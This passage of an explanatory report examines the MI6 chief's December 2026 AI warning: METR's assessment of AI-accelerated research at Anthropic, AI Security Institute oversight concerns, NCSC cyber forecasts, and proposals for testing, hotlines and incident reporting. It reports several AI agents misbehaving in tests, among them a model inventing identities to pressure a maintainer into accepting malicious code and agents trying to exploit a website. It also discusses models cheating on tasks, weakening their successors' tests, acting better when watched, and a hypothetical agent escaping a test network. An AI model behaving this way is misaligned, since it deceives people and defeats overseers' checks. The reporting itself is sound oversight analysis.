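The result has major limitations. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. The figures also come from benchmarks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they have to trust Metreweli's.

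The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, with little of the increase due to AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason step by step. One good idea can therefore double the pace for a while. METR's starting point already includes most of that faster period, so the latest doubling would come on top of it. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the start of the latest doubling in late 2025.

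Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it conceded that it might plausibly have passed that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

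*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November, a month before Metreweli spoke, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Metreweli may have had something similar in mind, since she said MI6 was "with the labs". If so, she used a much more dramatic term for it, because a company can double its pace while people still choose the direction of the research.

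### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires making researchers much more than twice as productive. Better models come from better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

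Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computers. In a simple economic model that gives them equal weight,

speed of finding methods = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten times, because a company that moves faster also runs out of easy ideas sooner. Others give different estimates of the boost needed to double the speed of progress.

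| Source | Boost to researchers needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research, an AI safety group | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project, in Redwood's account | About 8 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic, in an earlier estimate | About 40 times |

Anthropic's figure follows from its statement that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the boost it observed, which staff reported as about fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that so large a boost is necessary. The disagreement affects timing, because a staff boost that would produce a modest gain by Anthropic's estimate would nearly double progress by Redwood's.

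Cotra says staff now report a boost of about 12 times, which would fit her estimate. But such reports are unreliable. In 2025 METR timed 16 experienced programmers who thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for relying on such judgements, and for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

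### What the AI Security Institute told Burnham

Faster research is dangerous if nobody can ensure the resulting systems do what people want. On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, who read part of their letter aloud to MPs the next day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as telling him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. As evidence that AI was already building AI, they cited Anthropic's 26% and a figure from OpenAI, which valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

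The problem starts in training, where developers reward answers that score well rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line. The model may learn to get high scores instead of doing what the developers wanted. Testing catches some of these failures, but testers can't try every situation, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

AI agents have already behaved in ways their developers didn't intend. In one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to an Anthropic disclosure summarised by Bot Mutiny. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website in October during another company's safety evaluation. Both tests affected people outside them, but people noticed and investigated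 the incidents, so they aren't examples of AI escaping human control.

Self-improvement could make such behaviour harder to correct. If a model that sometimes cheats on its tasks also writes the tests for its successor, it may leave out the test that would have caught the cheating, and the successor may then cheat more often. Anthropic lists this kind of compounding as one possible future. It also lists a more hopeful one, in which capable models find better safety methods than people have.

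Anthropic has already found that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Its engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company now has Claude review every change as well. When Anthropic tested this on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused failures of the Claude website. That makes Claude's review a useful addition, but it would still have missed the other two thirds.

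In the institute's warning, De Zoete and Burnikell described a lack of assurance, which is a narrower claim than saying that humanity is about to lose control. If an engineer can't show that a bridge will carry heavier lorries, that doesn't prove the bridge will collapse, but it is a good reason not to send the lorries across yet.

### How soon

Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" projection reaches superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

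The AI researcher Ege Erdil has argued that AI will develop much more slowly, over decades. In the essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil wrote that research depends on experiments and computing power as well as thinking, so a huge number of artificial researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers.

Some recent evidence supports Erdil. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers it spoke to reported "signs of life". In November Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest public ones, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, even if the estimate is rough, makes it risky to assume that AI will be unable to do the remaining tasks for decades.

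"Imminent" is a fair description of AI leading much of the research at the top companies, and at Anthropic this has probably begun. The word is too strong for self-sustaining acceleration, because a single doubling could be either a one-off gain or the start of such acceleration. If the acceleration is self-sustaining, the pace will keep rising without a matching increase in staff or computers, but Anthropic withheld most of the measurements needed to check this.

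Even a slower course could leave governments short of time, because they often take years to negotiate a treaty. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that she was kept awake by how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond.

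## How other officials have described the threat

In May 2025, nineteen months before Metreweli spoke, the NCSC published predictions about AI and cyberattacks that outsiders can now check. Pat McFadden, who later told MPs about the attack on the DWP, presented them at a conference that month as a Cabinet Office minister. He said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor.

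### The NCSC's predictions for 2027

The predictions in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* concern break-ins to computer systems, not influence operations. The analysts drew on secret intelligence, academic work, published sources and information from companies. Unlike Metreweli, they used the government's probability scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50% and "unlikely" 25 to 35%.

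The scores below are provisional, since the period isn't over.

| Prediction | Stated likelihood | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use | Almost certain | Right about the time; AI's share is unclear |
| Attacks on unpatched systems will increase | Almost certain | Correct, as in the PaperCut campaign |
| Many organisations will fall behind the few that keep pace | Almost certain | Correct |
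| AI's biggest contribution will be finding and exploiting flaws | Highly likely | Correct so far |
| AI will improve existing methods, not create new ones | Highly likely | Correct so far |
| Criminals will misuse AI tools made for security testing | Highly likely | Correct, as with Artex |
| Skilled attackers will use AI to work at scale and avoid detection | Highly likely | Right about scale; the tools are still noisy |
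| Attacks will become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Mixed |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | No public measure |
| Fully automated advanced attacks will appear | Unlikely | Close, but not clearly |

The NCSC recorded 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the previous year's number, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports 80 the next year, a fall of 61%. Cases that needed the NCSC's help also fell, from 429 to 337, although organisations sent it slightly more reports.

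The NCSC may have graded incidents differently in the two years. The second count also ended on 31 August 2026, the day the PaperCut operator started work, so it excludes the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September. The prediction may still come true, but these figures show no sign that serious attacks on Britain became more common in the first full year after the NCSC made it.

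The prediction about automation is hard to judge because the analysts didn't define "fully automated" or "advanced". They expected skilled attackers to stay involved. The PaperCut agents did most of the work, but a person had chosen the product to attack and set up the agents. That probably isn't full automation, though it is much closer than most people would have expected in May 2025. The analysts had put the chance that they were wrong at about three in ten.

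They seem to have underestimated what an ordinary attacker could do. They expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, and nearly everyone else to adapt commercial or open-source models. The PaperCut operator did adapt an open model, but that model was good enough to turn an advisory into a working attack in an afternoon.

The analysts' biggest omission was the mathematics of encryption. They mentioned weak encryption only as a mistake by careless developers, and did not predict that AI would find weaknesses in the encryption methods themselves. They sensibly warned that "technical surprise is likely", but did not say where to expect it.

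This is a good record, but many of the predictions were easy to get right because they didn't specify how large an increase would be, so even a small rise would count as a success. The NCSC had already predicted in January 2024, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, that the volume and impact of attacks would rise. A forecast that attackers would exploit half of all newly targeted flaws within a day would have been much more useful to a company setting its patching deadlines. Still, the analysts correctly identified the discovery of flaws as AI's main contribution a year before Mythos, when much of the public discussion was about convincing phishing emails.

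### Warnings from 2025 and 2026

Most official statements in 2025 treated the worst dangers as possibilities. In July, *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House, warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks to national security, including cyberattacks. In October, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to research weapons and targets, and that hostile states were using it to improve their cyberattacks. He also said MI5 had to start thinking about AI systems that might escape human oversight, but stressed that he wasn't predicting the kind of scenario seen in Hollywood films.

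Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, gave more practical advice that month. She told companies that some attacks would get through, and asked whether they had tested their emergency plans and kept paper copies. GCHQ publishes its detailed judgements on AI mostly through the NCSC.

Allied cyber agencies also worried about attacks on AI. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. That December, a larger group advised industrial operators on how to connect AI to their equipment safely. An attacker who could mislead an AI system controlling a pump might not need to break into the pump's own computer.

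Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and more than 100 independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the February 2026 edition. They found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI. To show what it could do, they cited a competition in which AI systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. They couldn't say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

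On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement that Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls "rare". The agencies said AI was likely to raise the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months. Martin quotes the statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

When he introduced the NCSC's annual review on 3 November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The NCSC also considered it highly likely that by 2028 criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their cyber operations.

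| Who and when | Main claim | How confident | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025 | AI will make attacks more frequent and intense | Almost certain | No named attacks or counts |
| White House, July 2025 | Powerful AI may create new security risks | "May" | None |
| MI5, October 2025 | Terrorists and states use AI; it might one day escape oversight | Certain about current use, not about escape | No detailed cases |
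| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Attackers use AI; its overall effect is unclear | Openly uncertain | Public research |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | AI will transform attack and defence within months | Firm about timing | General observations of attackers |
| NCSC, November 2026 | AI-powered ransomware will hit infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Incident totals, but no such attack yet |
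| Metreweli, December 2026 | Broad, complex cyber disruption is coming | "Should expect" | The race to patch |

### Where they agree and differ

These officials broadly agree that AI lets attackers work faster, attack more targets and succeed with less skill. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want. For example, criminals who already demand ransoms will probably keep demanding them, but from more victims.

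This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the Five Eyes agencies share intelligence, so a joint statement by all five may rest on the same few sources. The NCSC and MI6 also exchange information. The *International AI Safety Report* provides better support because it is based largely on public research. Security companies also provide better support when they observe the attacks directly.

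Officials differ over what attackers will exploit. Horne said the expected rise was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because organisations had tolerated old vulnerabilities for too long, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). The NCSC's figures support him. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an exposed application, a remote access service, a phishing message or a stolen account. Martin adds that state-sponsored hackers also often used flaws that already had a patch. Metreweli put more weight on flaws that AI had newly discovered.

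They also emphasise different attackers. In a 2026 lecture, Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents in the year to May that affected critical infrastructure or the organisations that support it. The NCSC believed states were behind about 75% of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have repeatedly denied such accusations. Horne considers China the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. But the NCSC specifically forecasts ransomware attacks on infrastructure, which are mainly carried out by criminals, and its warning about Artex covers criminals too.

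Both views could be right. Criminals need victims to notice an attack and pay, but a state preparing for war may prefer to stay hidden for years. The NCSC could therefore find many state intrusions while the public mostly notices the criminal ones.

Perhaps the most important disagreement is over who gains in the end. The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, who control their own systems and can decide what counts as normal behaviour there. It reports that the government used frontier AI to search its own networks for weaknesses in Project DROMOS. The project began as a four-week pilot and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical, though this helps only if somebody repairs them. The NCSC also says defenders will keep the advantage only if they invest.

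### Ratcliffe's response

As quoted by Gulf News, CIA director Ratcliffe sounded almost cheerful when he replied to Metreweli the same day at the Reagan National Defense Forum. He said AI "can do amazing things" and called it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

According to Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek report that draws on AP, Ratcliffe also discussed the dangers of AI and repeated a comparison he first made in June between the most advanced models and "digital nuclear weapons". He said that final decisions must stay with people. Metreweli had praised AI's "incredible life-enhancing potential". Both saw benefits and dangers in AI, though Ratcliffe's comparison was more alarming than most of what Metreweli said.

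Ratcliffe didn't contradict Metreweli's account of the threat, but he implied a different response. Metreweli wanted countries, including China, to manage the danger together. Ratcliffe told the forum that whoever wins the current technological race will lead the world in the future. He thinks the United States is ahead of China, although China has narrowed the gap in some areas. Earlier in the year, he said of the CIA's own use of new technology that "we have to move fast", because a risk-free approach doesn't exist (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

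A government can try to do both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing to build better ones. But the two aims conflict. A company that believes its country must win has less reason to delay a model for another month of testing, and a rival government has less reason to trust an offer of talks.

The nuclear comparison is also misleading in one respect. Only a few countries have been able to make nuclear weapons, because the materials are scarce and the factories are hard to hide, whereas the PaperCut operator could download a capable model. A country that is ahead in the AI race has a stronger model, but a criminal can still use a weaker one against its schools.

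### Secret evidence

The declassified 2025 assessment names no attacks and gives no figures that a reader could check. The same is true of much that intelligence chiefs say in public. Two days after the Doha speech, The Irish Times' *Public interventions by spy chiefs can be problematic for democracy* (2026) noted that governments have recently used their intelligence services "as instruments of public diplomacy". A government that does this can publish the judgements that help its policy and withhold the others.

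Warnings based on secret evidence can still be right. In the winter of 2021–22, the American and British governments published intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many people doubted it because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons, but Russia invaded in February 2022.

Some evidence about cyberattacks also comes from outside government, such as GreyNoise's reconstruction of the PaperCut campaign. This answers the doubt about AI-assisted hacking in general. It doesn't help verify the claim that AI enabled the DWP attack, or claims about China's intentions, because no outsider has seen the evidence for either.

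### Budgets and powers

An agency funded to fight a danger has a reason to make it sound large. The review in which the NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on infrastructure also described £130 million of new programmes. Martin reports that £70 million is for a centre that will use AI to search for vulnerabilities across British infrastructure and the economy. The other £60 million is for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. In the United States, the NSA's reported request to control cryptography research would increase the agency's power as well as safety.

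However, the NCSC's behaviour doesn't fit the suspicion very well. An agency that wanted to frighten ministers would be unlikely to report a 61% fall in nationally significant incidents, or to tell organisations that ordinary precautions could prevent nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks. Martin reports that the NCSC even wrote in its November statement that the attackers' tools provided "no new capability" that a typical attacker would lack.

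The sums are also small compared with the possible losses. Government research cited by the NCSC estimates that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. If the new programmes prevented 1% of that, they would save £147 million a year, more than their £130 million cost. But the programmes may not work, and much of the £14.7 billion has nothing to do with AI. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, reported about £196 million in direct costs from a 2025 attack that officials have not publicly linked to AI.

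### AI companies as witnesses

Officials rely heavily on what AI companies tell them, and even a frightening report can help a company sell AI by making its models seem powerful. After Anthropic described in November 2025 how the Chinese group had used Claude, the British security consultant Daniel Card dismissed the report as marketing. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group didn't believe attackers could get so much out of models that often refused or misled everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't released the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Schneier and VulnCheck later raised similar objections to Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing.

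Beaumont's complaint is fair, because reports on intrusions normally include such traces, and they would have let outsiders test the claim. But Anthropic also reported Claude's mistakes, such as inventing passwords, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

The case no longer depends on Anthropic. Stenberg of curl had good reason to be hostile to AI, but he accepts that it now finds real bugs. The PaperCut operator used a Chinese model that no American company was promoting. GreyNoise and Blackpoint sell protection against attacks, so they aren't neutral sources on that campaign. But they investigated it separately, which makes their findings harder to dismiss, and they published far more detail than Anthropic had.

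### AI as an excuse

An organisation that neglected its security can benefit from blaming AI, because an attack that used advanced AI sounds harder to prevent than one that used an old password nobody had deleted. The British government has this incentive too. Burnham described the DWP attack as AI-enabled less than a year after the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed, as Martin notes.

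In 2025 researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security published a working paper stating that about 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Beaumont, who tracks many ransomware groups, said the paper claimed without evidence that nearly all of them used AI. It even included Emotet, an old malware operation that had nothing to do with modern AI. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack, also ridiculed the paper, and MIT withdrew it.

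These critics are right that most attacks still succeed because of ordinary mistakes, and the NCSC agrees with them. But AI can make an ordinary mistake much more dangerous. Suppose 10,000 organisations have each left an old password on the internet, and a criminal working by hand can examine 50 organisations a year. Each organisation then has a 0.5% chance a year of having its password found by this criminal, and could expect to leave it there for decades without being caught. If AI agents let the same criminal examine 5,000 organisations a year, the chance rises to 50%, even though the password is just as easy to delete as before.

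## What she asked governments, companies and individuals to do

Metreweli urged everyone to "act now" and, "whether a state, business or individual", to follow their national cyber security guidance, according to AFP's report on Geo News. Her requests to AI companies and governments are harder to carry out because they depend on competing companies and rival governments trusting one another.

### Following the NCSC's advice

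The NCSC advises households to secure their email accounts first, because anyone who controls an email account can use it to reset the owner's passwords on most other websites. The account needs a password that its owner uses nowhere else (the NCSC suggests three random words) and two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. A passkey is better still, because it is a secret stored on the phone or computer that works only with the real website. A customer who lands on a fake bank page then has no password to give away. The NCSC also tells people to switch on automatic updates and back up important data.

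Businesses get the same advice, but they should also keep at least one backup disconnected from the network, because an intruder who controls the network can delete every copy attached to it. They should also practise recovering, and the NCSC provides free exercises called Exercise in a Box. Recovery can be hard even with intact backups. After a ransomware attack in October 2023, the British Library still had safe copies of its digital collections, but the criminals had destroyed servers it needed to restore them, and some services stayed down for months.

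Some of these measures work much better than others when attackers have an exploit within hours of a disclosure, or before it.

| Advice | What it can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Shorten the exposure window | Protect a machine before the patch exists |
| Two-step verification or a passkey | Stop most attackers who have stolen a password | Stop an exploit that bypasses the login, as the PHP flaws did |
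| Taking machines off the public internet | Keep most attackers from reaching the flaw | Protect a website that needs visitors |
| A disconnected backup | Let the owner recover deleted or scrambled files | Get stolen files back |
| Rehearsed recovery | Shorten the outage | Prevent the break-in |

Some official advice now allows too much time for updates. Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, has long given organisations 14 days to install critical ones, which would have been too long in the PaperCut campaign. The NCSC's newer advice to patch within hours makes sense for machines exposed to the internet, but a school with one part-time technician can't patch that quickly by hand. It would probably do better to let its suppliers install updates automatically and accept that one will occasionally break something.

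Only about 40% of businesses in the government's 2025 survey used two-step verification, although the NCSC had recommended it for years. People also can't protect data that somebody else holds. Universal Credit claimants, for example, couldn't have prevented the attack on the DWP by choosing better passwords.

### Keeping supplies at home

Burnham's government has urged the public to stock up on goods, and Metreweli repeated the advice, according to The Jerusalem Post. She presented it as preparation for "escalation and confrontation," not only for cyberattacks.

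The government's Prepare website, which dates from 2024, suggests a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a power bank, a first aid kit, and food that needs no cooking. Its minimum is 2.5 to 3 litres of drinking water per person per day, or 10 litres to allow for cooking and washing. At the minimum, a family of four would need 30 to 36 litres for three days.

These supplies would help if an attack stopped a water company's pumps or a supermarket's deliveries. A family with water at home doesn't have to queue for it, so emergency workers can concentrate on people who have none. But the supplies run out after a few days. The families who would suffer most from another attack on the DWP are those who depend on benefits, and they can least afford to buy extra food. Advice like this works best when people stock up gradually, because a sudden rush to the shops would cause shortages.

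### Opening the laboratories

Metreweli urged AI developers to open their laboratories and technology to testing, and to keep people involved in all key decisions, according to Newsday. In an outside test, a company gives independent experts access to a model, usually before its release. The experts try to make it do something dangerous, such as complete a practice intrusion or give useful advice on a biological weapon, and report the results to the company. The company can then strengthen its safeguards, delay the model or release it anyway.

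Testers' access varies, and it limits what they can discover.

| What the testers have | What they can find out | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model as customers will get it | How easily someone can get around its safeguards | What it could do without them |
| The model with its safeguards removed | Its most dangerous abilities | How it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test |
| Internal records and interviews with staff | How the company uses AI and what has gone wrong | Whatever the company withholds or nobody recorded |

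Anthropic has given British and American government testers versions of its models without safeguards. METR's eleven weeks inside the company went further, though Anthropic redacted much of the published evidence. The Labour MP Liam Byrne raised this with Burnham on 30 November and asked whether the companies would really accept his safety principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies and even they were becoming worried, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

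In Britain, all this access is voluntary. The AI Security Institute can't demand a model or stop a release, and the Prime Minister's Office says Burnham is "offering" the companies the institute's independent evaluations. Laws elsewhere require more. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess their risks, and its code of practice calls for many of them to use outside evaluators. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans but doesn't require them to let outsiders test their models.

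Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". The American nuclear regulator has done something similar since the late 1970s. Its resident inspectors work at each power plant, so they can watch how staff behave day to day as well as during scheduled inspections. An embedded AI tester could see models that a company uses internally and never sells. But the nuclear inspectors work for a regulator that can shut a plant down, while a tester who is there by invitation has to consider whether a harsh report will end their access.

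With an open-weight model, the testing has to come before the release, since the company can't recall the model afterwards.

### Keeping people in key decisions

The usual way to keep a person involved in an AI agent's decisions is to make the agent ask for approval. This can reduce the danger of an agent deleting a database or attacking someone outside a test, but it becomes unworkable with too many requests. If an engineer's agents ask for approval 400 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes three hours and twenty minutes. Checking 4,000 requests would take 33 hours, so the engineer would have to approve most of them unread.

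A company can require an engineer's approval only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model, starting a large training run or giving an agent access to a customer's systems. These are probably what Metreweli meant by key decisions. This approach depends on someone sorting the decisions correctly, and if an AI system does the sorting, it also controls which ones the engineer sees.

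### The King's principles

Metreweli said regulation "will lag the exponential development of this technology", according to Newsday, so people shouldn't "wait to be compelled". One example she gave was the ten principles that King Charles had unveiled at Buckingham Palace the day before. He had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September to ask whether they could agree on any principles, and the discussions continued in private afterwards, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, a British charity that brings together American and European leaders, ran those discussions and published the principles.

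Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop the principles, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Under the principles, as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people must always control it because the "stakes are ultimate". Developers must also deal with its unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Other principles cover caution with the most advanced systems, a fair division of benefits and burdens, the environment, and satisfying work.

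The principles aren't meant as regulation. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, praised the King's initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to the values people want to live by. A company can therefore support caution in general and still decide for itself how much a particular model needs.

Earlier voluntary promises were more specific and still led to disputes. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the promise. They could make that accusation because outsiders could check what Google had promised, but it is much harder to accuse a company of not being prudent enough.

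The King can still be useful as a host. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told AP that Britain can bring people together partly because it isn't competing with the United States and China for the lead. But the four companies the press named are all American or American-owned, and they don't include DeepSeek, whose model the PaperCut operator used.

### How an AI hotline would work

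Metreweli told governments, "We need not agree on everything". She wanted the West and China to agree at least on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, joint testing and the rule that people stay in control, according to *MI6 Chief Warns AI Poses 'Potentially Catastrophic Risks'* (Faisal, 2026). Testing may prevent a crisis, a hotline is for its first minutes and hours, and incident reports help people learn from it later.

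The best-known hotline connected Washington and Moscow from 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text rather than speech, so each side could translate a message carefully before replying. An AI hotline would also need staff around the clock, an agreed message format and a list of incidents worth reporting.

Suppose an agent that an American company is testing escapes its practice network and starts breaking into Chinese hospitals. This is plausible, since agents under test tried to exploit Epoch AI's website in October. Officials in Beijing would see American machines attacking hospitals. With a hotline, an American duty officer could tell them which addresses the agent was using, when it started and when the company expected to have it shut down. Chinese engineers could then block those addresses and see whether the attack stopped.

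They would first have to check that the message was genuine, using the digital signatures that Metreweli is worried about. They could then compare the addresses and times with their own records. They couldn't easily check that the attack was an accident, because an American agency might have attacked the hospitals deliberately and invented the runaway test when someone noticed. The company's logs would help, but they may contain trade secrets and working exploits that no American official would want to hand over. If a government lied on a hotline, the hotline would lose some of its value the next time, but this is a weak deterrent in a crisis serious enough to justify lying.

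Hotlines also fail in simpler ways. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators thought might be a nuclear missile. Norway had warned Russia weeks earlier, but the warning never reached the operators. Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before they realised the rocket was heading away from Russia. An AI hotline would have to reach the engineers who defend hospitals and power companies as well as a foreign ministry.

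When officials refuse to talk openly, intelligence services sometimes carry messages for them. The MI6 officer Michael Oatley kept a secret channel to the IRA for years while the British government insisted it didn't negotiate with terrorists. Metreweli said in Doha that she had felt the value of such "quiet channels", and that adversaries were often just as worried by the changes in the world.

### Reporting incidents

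The American duty officer in the example can warn Beijing only if the company has told the government. Reporting laws differ in whom they cover and how soon a report is due.

| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | 24 hours for a serious attack |
| EU code of practice on general-purpose AI | Developers of the most powerful models that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
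| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The British bill applies mainly to organisations that suffer attacks. A British hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken in, but the company that developed the agent would have no duty to report it. Most of the other deadlines are also too long for a hotline, since the PaperCut agents finished their whole campaign in two days.

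Incident reports are more useful for learning. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which can't fine them or take away their licences. NASA removes their names and shares the lessons. An AI company might similarly admit that an agent nearly escaped a test if the report didn't go straight to its competitors, customers and lawyers. A confidential system would still miss any failure the company didn't notice.

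### Testing models together

Governments have some practice at joint testing. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1, which they could all run because it is open-weight, and compared their results. Small differences in test setup could change the score, so an exercise like this helps testers agree on what a score means.

The same approach could work with China. An American company won't send its best unreleased model to Beijing, but both governments can already download and test China's open-weight models. American government testers published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. The two governments could also exchange testing methods and each test their own companies' models. Each would then have to trust that the other had tested honestly, and on the same model the company later released.

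Some tests aren't safe to share. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon has to include the answers, which would be useful to a weapons programme.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By the time Metreweli spoke, the United States and China had already announced part of what she wanted. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. The channel's value will depend on details such as which incidents it covers and who answers at night. It connects only two countries, so Britain would still need its own line to Beijing or a place on this one.

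The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

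Xi and President Biden made an earlier, narrower promise in November 2024, when both affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises are hard to verify, because an inspector who can count missile launchers still can't tell from outside whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or approved it within two seconds. The governments could show each other their procedures and training, though military planners would hesitate to reveal how long an officer has to decide.

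Still, an unverified rule can be worth having because it gives officers a reason to object to any proposal for a fully automatic system, and it gives the two governments something to discuss. Metreweli said China's government "has a valuable voice" on managing AI, according to The Jerusalem Post. Any rule that left out China would also leave out DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen.

### The Manchester Compact

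Burnham had set out Britain's own proposal five days before the speech. Constantin quotes him as telling MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point where it could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". The AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's help to other countries.

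He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. The right-hand column below gives a tentative account of what each would require in practice.

| Guardrail | What someone would have to check |
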